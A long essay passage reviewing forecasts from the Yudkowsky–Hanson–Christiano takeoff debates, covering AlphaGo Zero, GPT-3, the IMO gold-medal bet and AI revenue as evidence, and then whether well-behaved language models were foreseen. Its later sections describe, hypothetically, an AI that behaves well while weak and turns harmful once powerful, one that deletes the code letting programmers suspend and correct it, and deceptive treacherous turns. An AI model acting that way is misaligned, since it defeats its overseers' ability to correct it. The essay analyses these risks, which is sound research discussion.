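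If informed people are still arguing fifteen years later about who won, the original claims were probably too vague to earn much credit. A later comment on the review compared some of the forecasts to the work of astrologers, who write things that will look correct afterwards without saying in advance what would count as being wrong. 1a3orn reached a similar conclusion after searching 700 pages for clear predictions, and advised readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

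### Yudkowsky's claim to vindication from Go

Yudkowsky had made such a claim himself, though he did name an event. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that DeepMind's new Go program favoured his position over Hanson's. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and passed human level after three days. It was simpler and stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind had moved far ahead of everybody else without buying specialised parts from other companies.

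He also pointed to how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the game. No program had redesigned itself in that time, so something like foom might not need self-improvement.

Yet Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He counted this in his favour because reality had been "more extreme" than his own position, in the direction away from Hanson's. Hanson, however, had never predicted slow progress in Go, and this way of scoring is legitimate only when both people have made a forecast. If one person predicts 10, another predicts 2 and the answer is 20, both are wrong and the second is more wrong.

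Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for rapid progress on narrow tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool that beat humans at a particular job, like programs that sort lists. His question was whether a single small system could outgrow the rest of the world over a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought that would take complicated combinations of many tools, and he did not expect AlphaGo Zero to be the last one needed. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

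Hanson was right that Go could not settle this, but his estimate of centuries looks very hard to defend now. He said better evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest AI systems turned out to be, and language models are the obvious candidates. Daniel Kokotajlo made this connection in a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, noting that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had beaten more specialised programs by using a simple standard design and a great deal of computing. By Hanson's own test, that supports Yudkowsky on architecture. It doesn't refute Hanson's point about content, because those models needed human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

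Christiano later tried to measure how surprising the Go programs were, in a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also works on forecasting AI. He used Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which at that rate meant sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and some exaggeration in the ratings, he still guessed that it was about ten years ahead of schedule.

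Go programs did improve in a large jump, and Christiano accepted this but still expected a gradual takeoff. Go was a misleading example for the question of useful AI, because hardly anyone needed a mediocre Go program, while a mediocre writing assistant has many uses. The years before Go programs became superhuman therefore produced almost nothing for the public.

### What Yudkowsky said about GPT-3

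In 2021 Yudkowsky extended his claim to GPT-3. He said he had argued to Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can design cars, so a general architecture should work in many fields. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more than even he had argued. 1a3orn searched the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the passage. The book does contain related passages, including a claim that an AI able to do biology research like a human could also learn many other jobs. But that claim is about the breadth of human-level AI, not of a simple subhuman model.

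The argument may have appeared somewhere outside the book, or Yudkowsky may have remembered its gist. Either way, a reader in 2008 could not have used it to predict GPT-3.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the period before superintelligence. He thought that if simple systems could become very capable through scaling alone, it was more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence. This is close to what has happened, but he wrote it after seeing GPT-3, so it counts as a revision of his earlier view.

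In a conversation published in late 2021, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. "Not especially that come to mind," Yudkowsky answered, adding that his model of the future did not generally let him know such things. This is the most direct evidence available on whether he foresaw years of useful subhuman AI, and it agrees with the texts. He also gave more credit for GPT-3 to Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction that scaling would work.

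In the same conversation, Yudkowsky conceded that the interval between the village idiot and Einstein was a little broader than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating. He still thought it would be "quite weird" for AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies to remain bad at science for long. He again left room for useful AI, since he expected people to make money from "industries that are mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does".

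But talking to Christiano and Cotra, he said that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations but is economically almost worthless. Christiano answered that GPT-3's main problem was being dumb, and that failing to cover every case mattered much less.

Christiano's diagnosis has held up better. The models that followed GPT-3 were still unreliable, but they were less dumb, and hundreds of millions of people found uses for them. Unreliability mattered less than the comparison with self-driving cars suggested, because a user can usually read a bad paragraph and discard it, while a passenger can't undo a car's mistake at a junction.

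### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The clearest forecast from these debates is about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds on this in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano separately gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. A gold medal does not settle that second forecast, since contestants can win gold without solving every problem.

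The terms were slightly ambiguous because both men had at some point talked about the end of 2025. On the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped everyone would use the stricter wording, which required the AI to be built before the Olympiad.

On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher, Alexander Wei, announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

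Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought an AI gold medal unlikely. He gave it a 16 per cent chance and Christiano gave it 8, so the result by itself favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, about 1.1 to one. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable to change one's mind less than these odds imply. Several readers had expected a higher chance than either man, including one who put it at 30 per cent.

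Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to perhaps 50, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on the smooth scaling of models. A shift that large implies that a gold medal is more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that is not. That seems too much for a result he described as mainly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. According to Wei, OpenAI had not relied on a narrow method made for the task. If so, the medal came from general progress in language models, which removes much of Christiano's reason for the shift.

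Christiano gave other reasons why the bet was weak evidence about takeoff. Automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and mattered little economically, so a jump there would not contradict his belief that crowded, profitable fields advance smoothly. There was also hardly any earlier trend to compare a jump with.

The gold medal showed that AI had become good at contest mathematics sooner than either man thought likely, but it did not show how fast takeoff would be. Christiano distinguishes fast from slow takeoff by how much impact weaker AI has on the world before stronger AI arrives, which a mathematics contest does not measure. By July 2025, large numbers of people had already been using weaker language models for more than two years.

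A bet on economic growth would have been closer to the real dispute. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and ten trillion dollars spent on training a single model. Christiano disagreed that the second would distinguish their views, since he expected spending on that scale only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. He gave a more than 25 per cent chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano admitted that a bet that paid out only then would be unsatisfying.

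## What AI revenue and economic growth say about fast takeoff

A bet on economic growth is settled too late to be much use, because growth may stay ordinary until takeoff is close, whichever side is right. Christiano later suggested watching AI companies' revenue instead. In a short online post (apparently from early 2023, since it forecasts that year's revenue), he complained that believers in a fast takeoff would not acknowledge what their view implied about earlier AI. He said Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him on this point.

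### Christiano's calculation

On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, but its supporters had not said how much less, so Christiano guessed on their behalf. He put the revenue at which a fast takeoff begins between $10 million a year, which ten people in a basement might earn, and $10 trillion, a little less than a slow takeoff requires. He gave each of the six powers of ten in that range a one-in-six chance.

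Suppose AI earns $1 billion a year and there has been no takeoff. Revenue has passed through two of the six powers of ten, so on the fast view there was a one-in-three chance that takeoff would have started by now, and a two-in-three chance that it would not. On the slow view it was nearly certain not to have started. The evidence therefore favours slow takeoff by 1 to 2/3, a factor of 3/2. In general, if revenue has reached R dollars a year without a takeoff, the factor is

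6/(13 − log₁₀ R).

At $100 billion, log₁₀ R is 11 and the factor is 3.

Christiano admitted that evidence of this kind could never favour a fast takeoff. He compared the two sides to a person who expects the world to end at a fixed time and another who expects it to end at some random moment before then. Each moment that passes without the world ending counts slightly against the second person. This is less unfair to believers in a fast takeoff than it sounds, because if a basement project had taken off while the whole industry earned $50 million, it would have refuted the slow view at once.

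### The figures for late 2026

Christiano had only a rough guess at AI revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October to sell shares to the public, now provides much better figures for one company. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. These are the firmest numbers available because American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing.

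The 2026 figures are less certain because the accounts for the year so far are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

Companies also publish annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports about $71 billion for Anthropic at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. This is the company's own measure, and the later figure counts a customer who leaves in November as if they had stayed for a year.

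OpenAI has published no accounts of this kind, and its figures come from unnamed people. One of them put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. In late September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop*, also from unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. But OpenAI told investors on 10 November that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The lower figure is easier to believe, because $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, and a company growing by nearly half each quarter would end the quarter somewhat above that rate, but not at $70 billion.

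Christiano later accepted that the range might extend to $100 trillion, which would make the factor 7/(14 − log₁₀ R). The table gives both versions.

| Revenue measure | Dollars a year | Factor, range to $10 trillion | Factor, range to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess for 2023 | 1 billion | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 billion | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | 35.3 billion | 2.45 | 2.03 |
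| Anthropic and OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 times four | 108 billion | 3.05 | 2.36 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, annualised at end of September | 121 billion | 3.13 | 2.40 |

The August and September reports had implied about $135 billion for the two companies together, or a factor of 3.2, so the correction to OpenAI's figure hardly matters. Even if the true total were half of $121 billion, the factor would still be 2.7, because halving revenue changes it by less than a third of a power of ten.

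The two companies count revenue differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For such sales, a company may have some choice about whether to count the customer's whole payment or only its own share. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of this year's revenue came from customers who broke its rules. However, the total leaves out Google and every other developer.

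Christiano thought cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, which depends on whether a transaction happens within one company or between two. Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, mostly on computing. This one company's commitments give a factor of 2.8, close to the factor calculated from revenue.

Christiano's revenue forecast did well. He guessed about $1 billion for 2023 and $10 billion within another two or three years. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year. He also thought the technology of early 2023 could eventually earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. Nobody can test that because the technology kept improving.

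### How much the starting range matters

A factor of 3.13 would move somebody who began undecided to about 76 per cent for slow takeoff, a real but modest shift. Christiano had planned to shift toward fast takeoff if an AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and that shift amounts to a factor of 2.3. If he applied both, the medal would cancel most of the effect of the revenue.

The factor also depends heavily on the range that Christiano chose for his opponents. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff had considered it equally likely at every dollar of AI revenue between zero and $10 trillion, instead of at every power of ten. Revenue of $121 billion would have ruled out only 1.2 per cent of the range, and the factor would be 1.01. If the same person had put 90 per cent of the probability on a takeoff before AI earned $100 billion, the factor would be ten.

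How surprised a believer in fast takeoff should be therefore depends on what that person expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky allowed for a $100 billion industry of artificial companions before AGI. He probably put less than two-thirds of his probability on takeoff happening before the AI industry reached $100 billion, so a factor of 3 is too large for him. The AI industry did reach that size in five years, though much of its recent growth has come from writing code.

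His 2008 definition of foom contains no such figure. A reader who came away from it imagining a small project with no customers overtaking the world from a basement would have had good reason to expect a takeoff long before AI earned $100 billion. That reader should update by more than a factor of 3.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected to the whole procedure. He expected a fast takeoff himself, meaning that less than two years would pass between people widely knowing how AGI could work and AI far surpassing us. But he thought that nothing yet built, including language models, was an early form of AGI.

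Christiano was therefore asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. Byrnes thought the theory of fast takeoff made no prediction about that, and that Christiano had treated the lack of a prediction as a forecast that spread probability evenly over six orders of magnitude.

Byrnes compared this to physics. The law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be wrong to claim that the law implicitly gives equal chances to every half-life from a tiny fraction of a second to the age of the universe, and then to count the actual figure of about twelve years as evidence against it. A physicist who believes in the law will predict the half-life from other knowledge, and this does not discredit the law. Byrnes would likewise predict the revenue of language models from what they can do and how large the markets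 are.

Christiano accepted that a theory of AGI could leave out other software, but not that a theory of takeoff speed could. If AI that is not AGI transforms the world first, takeoff has been slow, whatever happens when AGI arrives. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must therefore expect that earlier AI will not transform the world, and that its impact will stop somewhere below about $10 trillion a year. Christiano wanted to know where. Byrnes may have been uncertain only about the range between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case he would learn nothing from an impact of $1 billion, but Christiano asked what principle would allow $1 trillion and rule out $10 trillion.

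He could see one good way to hold the view without making predictions about existing systems, which was to expect AGI so soon that other AI would not have time to grow large.

Byrnes raised the further possibility that ordinary AI might become about as important as cars, the printing press or the internet and then level off. That would be a huge effect by everyday standards, but it might not change how anyone should prepare for AGI. He said people in AI safety care about slow takeoff because it should bring small failures that resemble the later large ones, and because AGI would arrive in a world so changed that today's plans would no longer fit. He could imagine language models mattering as much as the internet without either of these happening.

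He also thought $1 billion was too easy a test. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so a sensible person would always have expected AI to earn $1 billion before any takeoff. The controversial claim was that it would earn something like $100 trillion, and he didn't think earning $1 billion supported that claim.

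Christiano answered that it had not been obvious that a model trained to imitate human writing could handle customer support or help programmers with their code. He had raised from 25 to 50 per cent his estimate of the chance that scaling up such systems would soon transform the world. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what the models could do ought to change their mind, but he did not see what more they would then learn from the revenue.

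### When silence counts against a theory

Byrnes is right about energy conservation, since no value for the half-life of tritium could make it false. But the comparison works only if the theory and the measurement are independent, and fast takeoff and AI revenue are not. AI revenue of $50 trillion a year before AGI would make fast takeoff false by Christiano's definition. Fast takeoff therefore implies something about AI revenue, even if it only rules out some values.

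Byrnes defines fast takeoff as two years from common knowledge of the method to superintelligence, which need not imply anything about AI's earlier economic effects. Like Yudkowsky's foom in 2008, this is a claim about the length of the jump, and the jump could happen in a world that language models had already transformed. So the claim one man defended was partly different from the claim the other attacked. But Byrnes's version no longer supports the practical warning that usually came with fast takeoff, that AGI would arrive in a world much like the present one. To keep that warning he needs a further assumption, which he supplies by predicting that the impact of language models will level off at the scale of the internet's.

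The theory of fast takeoff makes no prediction about AI revenue, so how strongly high revenue should count against a believer depends on what they would have expected on other grounds. Suppose slow takeoff implied a 90 per cent chance that AI revenue would reach $100 billion, and it did. If a believer in fast takeoff, thinking only about markets, would also have said 90 per cent, nobody needs to change their mind. If the believer would have said 30 per cent, the result favours slow takeoff by three to one.

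Byrnes's translation example shows that 90 is a fair number for $1 billion. The example is less convincing for the present total, which is about twice what he thought the entire translation industry was worth. He could add other industries, since he said translation was just one. But each addition makes the forecast look more like Christiano's, in which AI is useful across many kinds of work. Writers who argued for a fast takeoff before 2018 rarely made that forecast.

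Byrnes's other premise is that language models are not on the way to AGI. If he is right, their revenue is no better evidence about takeoff than spreadsheet sales are. He expected language models to level off while still mainly assisting clever people, because he doubted that they could keep inventing new concepts and correcting old ones without going wrong. He thought future systems would be able to do this, and that they might reach radical superintelligence within a couple of years of the method being known. He held all these views with low confidence.

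The record since then is mixed. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. That is a lot for an assistant, but people still choose most of the research, and METR found in tests that models were weak at open-ended work, roughly where Byrnes expected them to have trouble.

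But even if some other design leads to AGI, language models may help to invent it. One reader of the exchange imagined a model that reads the published neuroscience, extracts useful ideas and tests them in new kinds of AI until one of them takes off within days. That takeoff would be sudden, but it would still depend on the product that companies have been selling. Revenue pays for the models and the computers they run on, so it would be a cause of the takeoff, whereas the half-life of tritium has no such connection with energy conservation.

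Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that AI is already levelling off. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144 per cent in the second quarter but only 47 per cent in the third, and demand for its coding tool may be nearing saturation. The October figures, however, show a rise from $71 billion to $81 billion in one month, which would come to about 48 per cent over a quarter, so growth had not slowed further. Christiano's question about where the plateau lies is still a good one, and anyone who answered $10 billion or $50 billion in 2023 would by now have been wrong.

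### Users, customers and world growth

AI's revenue greatly understates how widely it is used. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in seven people alive. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* reports that Google's Gemini has 1 billion users, many of whom presumably also use ChatGPT.

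Companies are also buying more. Anthropic had 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Rijo reports revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. But five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion on the unaudited figures.

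The $121 billion is only about 0.1 per cent of world output, which was $118 trillion last year according to a World Bank figure quoted by Mint. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the two companies' revenue rose by roughly $90 billion a year. Even if all of that had been additional output, it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output. It leaves out the benefit to free users, the value of the time paying customers save above what they pay, and the construction of data centres. It also includes payments for chips and electricity that are counted again as other companies' sales. Even if the true effect were five times larger, it would be less than half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from the normal fluctuations of the world economy.

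To pass Christiano's test, the economy must double in four years, which requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year. At a steady pace, an economy of $118 trillion would grow by $22 trillion in the first year and by more in each of the next three. The research firm IDC puts the whole economic impact of AI through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, about the same as that first year's growth, though Anthropic called the estimate probably too low.

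Yudkowsky had expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent until everybody suddenly died, which fits the ordinary growth seen alongside widespread AI. He deserves a little credit for this, particularly because AI now has over a billion users, and someone told that in 2018 might well have predicted a visible boom. But ordinary growth barely favours his view over Christiano's, because both expected it. Christiano wrote in his post about revenue that, on either view, AI would have a large effect on total output only fairly close to the end, which was why he looked at revenue.

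The test is unresolved, but little time remains for a four-year doubling if takeoff comes soon. If world output grew by a steady 19 per cent a year from the start of 2027, it would double by the end of 2030. Some of the four years can be ordinary, but growth in the others must then be much faster. If output grows by about 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 to double by the end of 2028. People who expect a slow takeoff by this measure, with its decisive events in 2027 or 2028, must therefore expect world growth to jump almost at once. This seems to be a problem for Christiano too, since he reportedly thinks that AI could take control within a year. A takeover differs from a doubling of output, but it could easily prevent the four-year doubling he expected to come first.

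Anthropic's November amendment, which Rijo quotes, warns investors that "we may imminently meet" the company's own definition of dramatically accelerated research progress attributable to AI. If that acceleration led directly to a takeoff, it would begin when the two largest sellers of language models had revenue equal to 0.1 per cent of world output and a billion people already used AI every week. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

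Investors appear to expect neither outcome. Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. El Cronista calculates that a company valued at $1.4 trillion would need $280 billion in annual revenue if the market priced it at five times sales. Anthropic's spending plans also require hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue, according to Understanding AI. These revenues are far above what any AI company earns today, but far below the tens of trillions in Christiano's slow takeoff. Competition could explain part of the shortfall, since one company might not capture most of the industry's income. Shareholders may also doubt that ordinary shares would mean much after a takeoff.

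Revenue will become more informative as it approaches the trillions. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought his view nearly ruled out revenue that high before takeoff. If the two companies kept growing at about 48 per cent a quarter, their combined revenue would reach $1 trillion a year in early 2028 and $10 trillion in the second half of 2029, though growth that fast seldom lasts. Under the probability distribution Christiano gave for fast takeoff, there is now a 48 per cent chance that takeoff comes before revenue reaches $1 trillion. Under his slow view, there is almost no chance of that. Reaching $1 trillion without a takeoff would therefore raise the factor favouring the slow view from about 3 to 6, while a takeoff before then would refute that view.

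## Whether well-behaved language models were foreseen, and what their behaviour shows

A company can sell AI to hundreds of millions of people only if the AI mostly does what they ask and rarely does serious harm. Language models have met that standard for about four years, apart from some alarming failures this summer. Optimists see this as evidence against the old warnings about AI. Pessimists answer that they always expected weak AI to behave well. That claim is easier to check than most claims of foresight, because Yudkowsky was already writing about the behaviour of immature AI in 2006.

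### Machines that learn to like smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, proposed building machines that love people. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that skill into more intelligent machines, which would get their reward from making people happy.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that examples do not determine what a machine has learned. A picture of 256 by 256 black or white dots has 65,536 dots, so there are 2^65,536 such pictures. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else, and an enormous number of these fit any given set of examples. A machine trained on smiles, frowns, cats and boats might later classify a tiny smiley face made of molecules as a smile, and if it were superintelligent, it could fill the galaxy with such faces.

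Yudkowsky then supposed that the machine had learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile. Even then, he wrote, it "would appear to work correctly during its childhood", because while it was weak it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own molecular factories, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles instead.

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in his book chapter on AI and global risk, drafted in 2006: an AI could work well while its programmers were smarter than it was, then cause a catastrophe once it surpassed them. He thought the obvious path to disaster was researchers mistakenly believing that their AI would be friendly. During the debate with Hanson in December 2008, he added in *What I Think, If Not Why* that testing could not guarantee that an AI had acquired the right values.

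One reader of "Magical Categories" suggested a stronger reason for early good behaviour. Pleasing a few programmers would produce hardly any smiles compared with what the machine could make later, so it would behave well mainly to trick them. Another reader expected companies to build early AI to make money, for example by picking stocks.

So by 2008 Yudkowsky had clearly described an AI that behaves well while it is weak, and had explained why this might not last. But he was describing what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of flawed machine. Its "childhood" could have been as short as an afternoon, and it had to please only its programmers.

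The same essay contains a story that points the other way. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, but he thought it illustrated a basic problem with learning from examples.

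The network in the story is weak, and it fails as soon as it leaves the laboratory. A reader who took it as typical would have expected AI products to pass their makers' tests and then fail for customers. Language models do sometimes fail this way, but people have used them for a very wide range of tasks that no developer tested, mostly with decent results. Yudkowsky is right about the number of possible concepts, but we can't tell much from that number alone about how often a trained network will learn the wrong one.

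### The 2021 statement

Yudkowsky made a more direct forecast in September 2021, in his commentary on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He wrote that before any AI plans carefully to avoid actions its operators would object to, "some little AI that partially grasps the big picture" will avoid some of them. He expected the operators to say "Yay what a good AI". He thought it less likely that they would recognise the danger and stop, and in that case he expected that they would be unable to fix the AI and somebody else would go ahead.

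He labelled the cheerful reaction "mainline", meaning he thought it the most likely course of events. This makes it a better forecast than the remarks about smiles, which depended on a particular design. But it deserves less credit for being early, because he had already seen GPT-3.

The forecast rests on the argument that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean will do nothing its operators would dislike, because they would probably catch it. The improvement from 95 to 100 per cent may be small, but it would change the AI's behaviour completely, because an AI certain of hiding everything can act. Yudkowsky thought the first AI able to hide its actions only partly might come just two hours before one that could hide them completely.

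He therefore predicted that early AI would look good to its operators, but not that it would behave well towards the public for years. Bostrom's 2014 story, which includes decades of mostly safe machines, comes closer to predicting that.

### Following instructions before AGI

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks the pessimists did get something wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he accepts that researchers at MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but doubted that it would care about them. His criticism concerns a separate problem, which MIRI called *value identification*, the problem of getting a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. An AI might understand people perfectly and still not give its makers such a function, because it could lie or stay silent.

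MIRI's researchers said this would be hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for his mother to be out of a building, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant, and it gave reasonable answers when they asked whether an outcome would be good or bad. Barnett concluded that MIRI should lower its estimate of how hard it is to get an AI to pursue what its makers intend, which is known as *alignment*. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was solved.

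Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble modelling reality. Barnett had granted that point at the start, so this doesn't answer his criticism. A better reply is that a function can score ordinary outcomes as people would and still be dangerous for an AI to maximize. If a powerful AI searches for the outcome with the highest score, it is likely to find one where the score is badly wrong. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky, in his essay about the genie, asked only for the judgments an ordinary person would make, and GPT-4 was approaching that level.

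Barnett also quotes a MIRI researcher who admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people at general science. The researcher said this had changed some of their thinking about AI. Barnett guesses that they expected AI to understand language only just before AGI, too late for anyone to use that ability to make AGI safe.

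This is the clearest error in the older pessimistic picture relevant to the years since 2022. A model that understands plain instructions long before it can do science independently is much easier to sell and to direct. But the error is about the order in which abilities arrived, and Yudkowsky's expectation that weak AI would behave well does not depend on that order.

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued more broadly in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well" and that most theoretical work on AI safety before GPT-3 had aged badly. In Belrose's view, the earlier researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they argued from first principles and came to expect machines that rigidly pursue a single goal. Belrose did not count it as misalignment when users trick a model into saying something harmful, because people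 can also trick a loyal human assistant who is trying to help.

Belrose was optimistic mainly because neural networks are *white boxes*. Engineers can read every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain, and gradient descent, the standard training method, can adjust all of those numbers. Belrose argued that if a model contained a secret plan to kill its makers, training would probably weaken the plan, because it would not improve the answers people rate. Belrose and Quintin Pope later put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes was much more pessimistic.

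The white-box argument is weaker than it looks, because we can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean. Training also puts little pressure on a network either to keep or to remove a plan that never affects its answers.

Belrose's optimism also depends on slow takeoff, in which developers can use well-tested AI to help check its successor. Belrose attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to fast takeoff. Good behaviour in today's models is much less reassuring if the next important system is far more capable.

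### Why a weak AI's behaviour may prove little

The pessimists reply that their theory is about AI strong enough to win a conflict with people. *Context disaster*, an undated reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how the same AI could behave well at first and badly later.

In simplified form, let U measure how well a plan serves the AI's goal and V how good it is for people, with V = 0 for never switching the AI on. The AI carries out whichever plan in its reach has the highest U. Call the plans open to it while it is weak A, and the larger set open to it later B. The problem arises when

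V(best plan in A) > 0 and V(best plan in B) < 0,

where "best" means highest in U. In the example of smiles, A contains telling jokes and curing illnesses, and B also contains making molecular smiley faces. The AI's goal has stayed the same, and so has the way it chooses.

Safeguards can fail in the same way. Suppose programmers add code that detects bad thoughts, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works throughout testing. A smarter version of the AI then notices that the code can only interfere with its current goals, and deletes it.

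In these cases the AI behaves well early on without any plan to deceive anyone, whereas in the deceitful version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, it behaves well so that its makers won't change its goals.

John Danaher, a philosopher, objected that on this view no amount of testing could ever show an AI to be safe. Yudkowsky accepted this for tests of outward behaviour. He imagined a stranger who is supposed to give you a billion dollars tomorrow but could instead steal ten billion from you. Today you test the stranger by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. Both an honest person and a con man would hand them over, so you learn almost nothing from the test. Yudkowsky suggested looking for evidence elsewhere, for example by monitoring an AI's thoughts for the first sign of an intention to hide them.

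Danaher later compared the pessimists to believers who say that malaria may secretly serve a benevolent God's purposes. The comparison is unfair to them, because a con man has an obvious reason to be polite, while the connection between malaria and some greater good is obscure. But the pessimists' argument applies to an AI only to the extent that the AI, like a con man, has a long-term plan and knows what its victim wants to see. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, granted that GPT-4's good character might be fake but found it more plausible that its training had generalised well.

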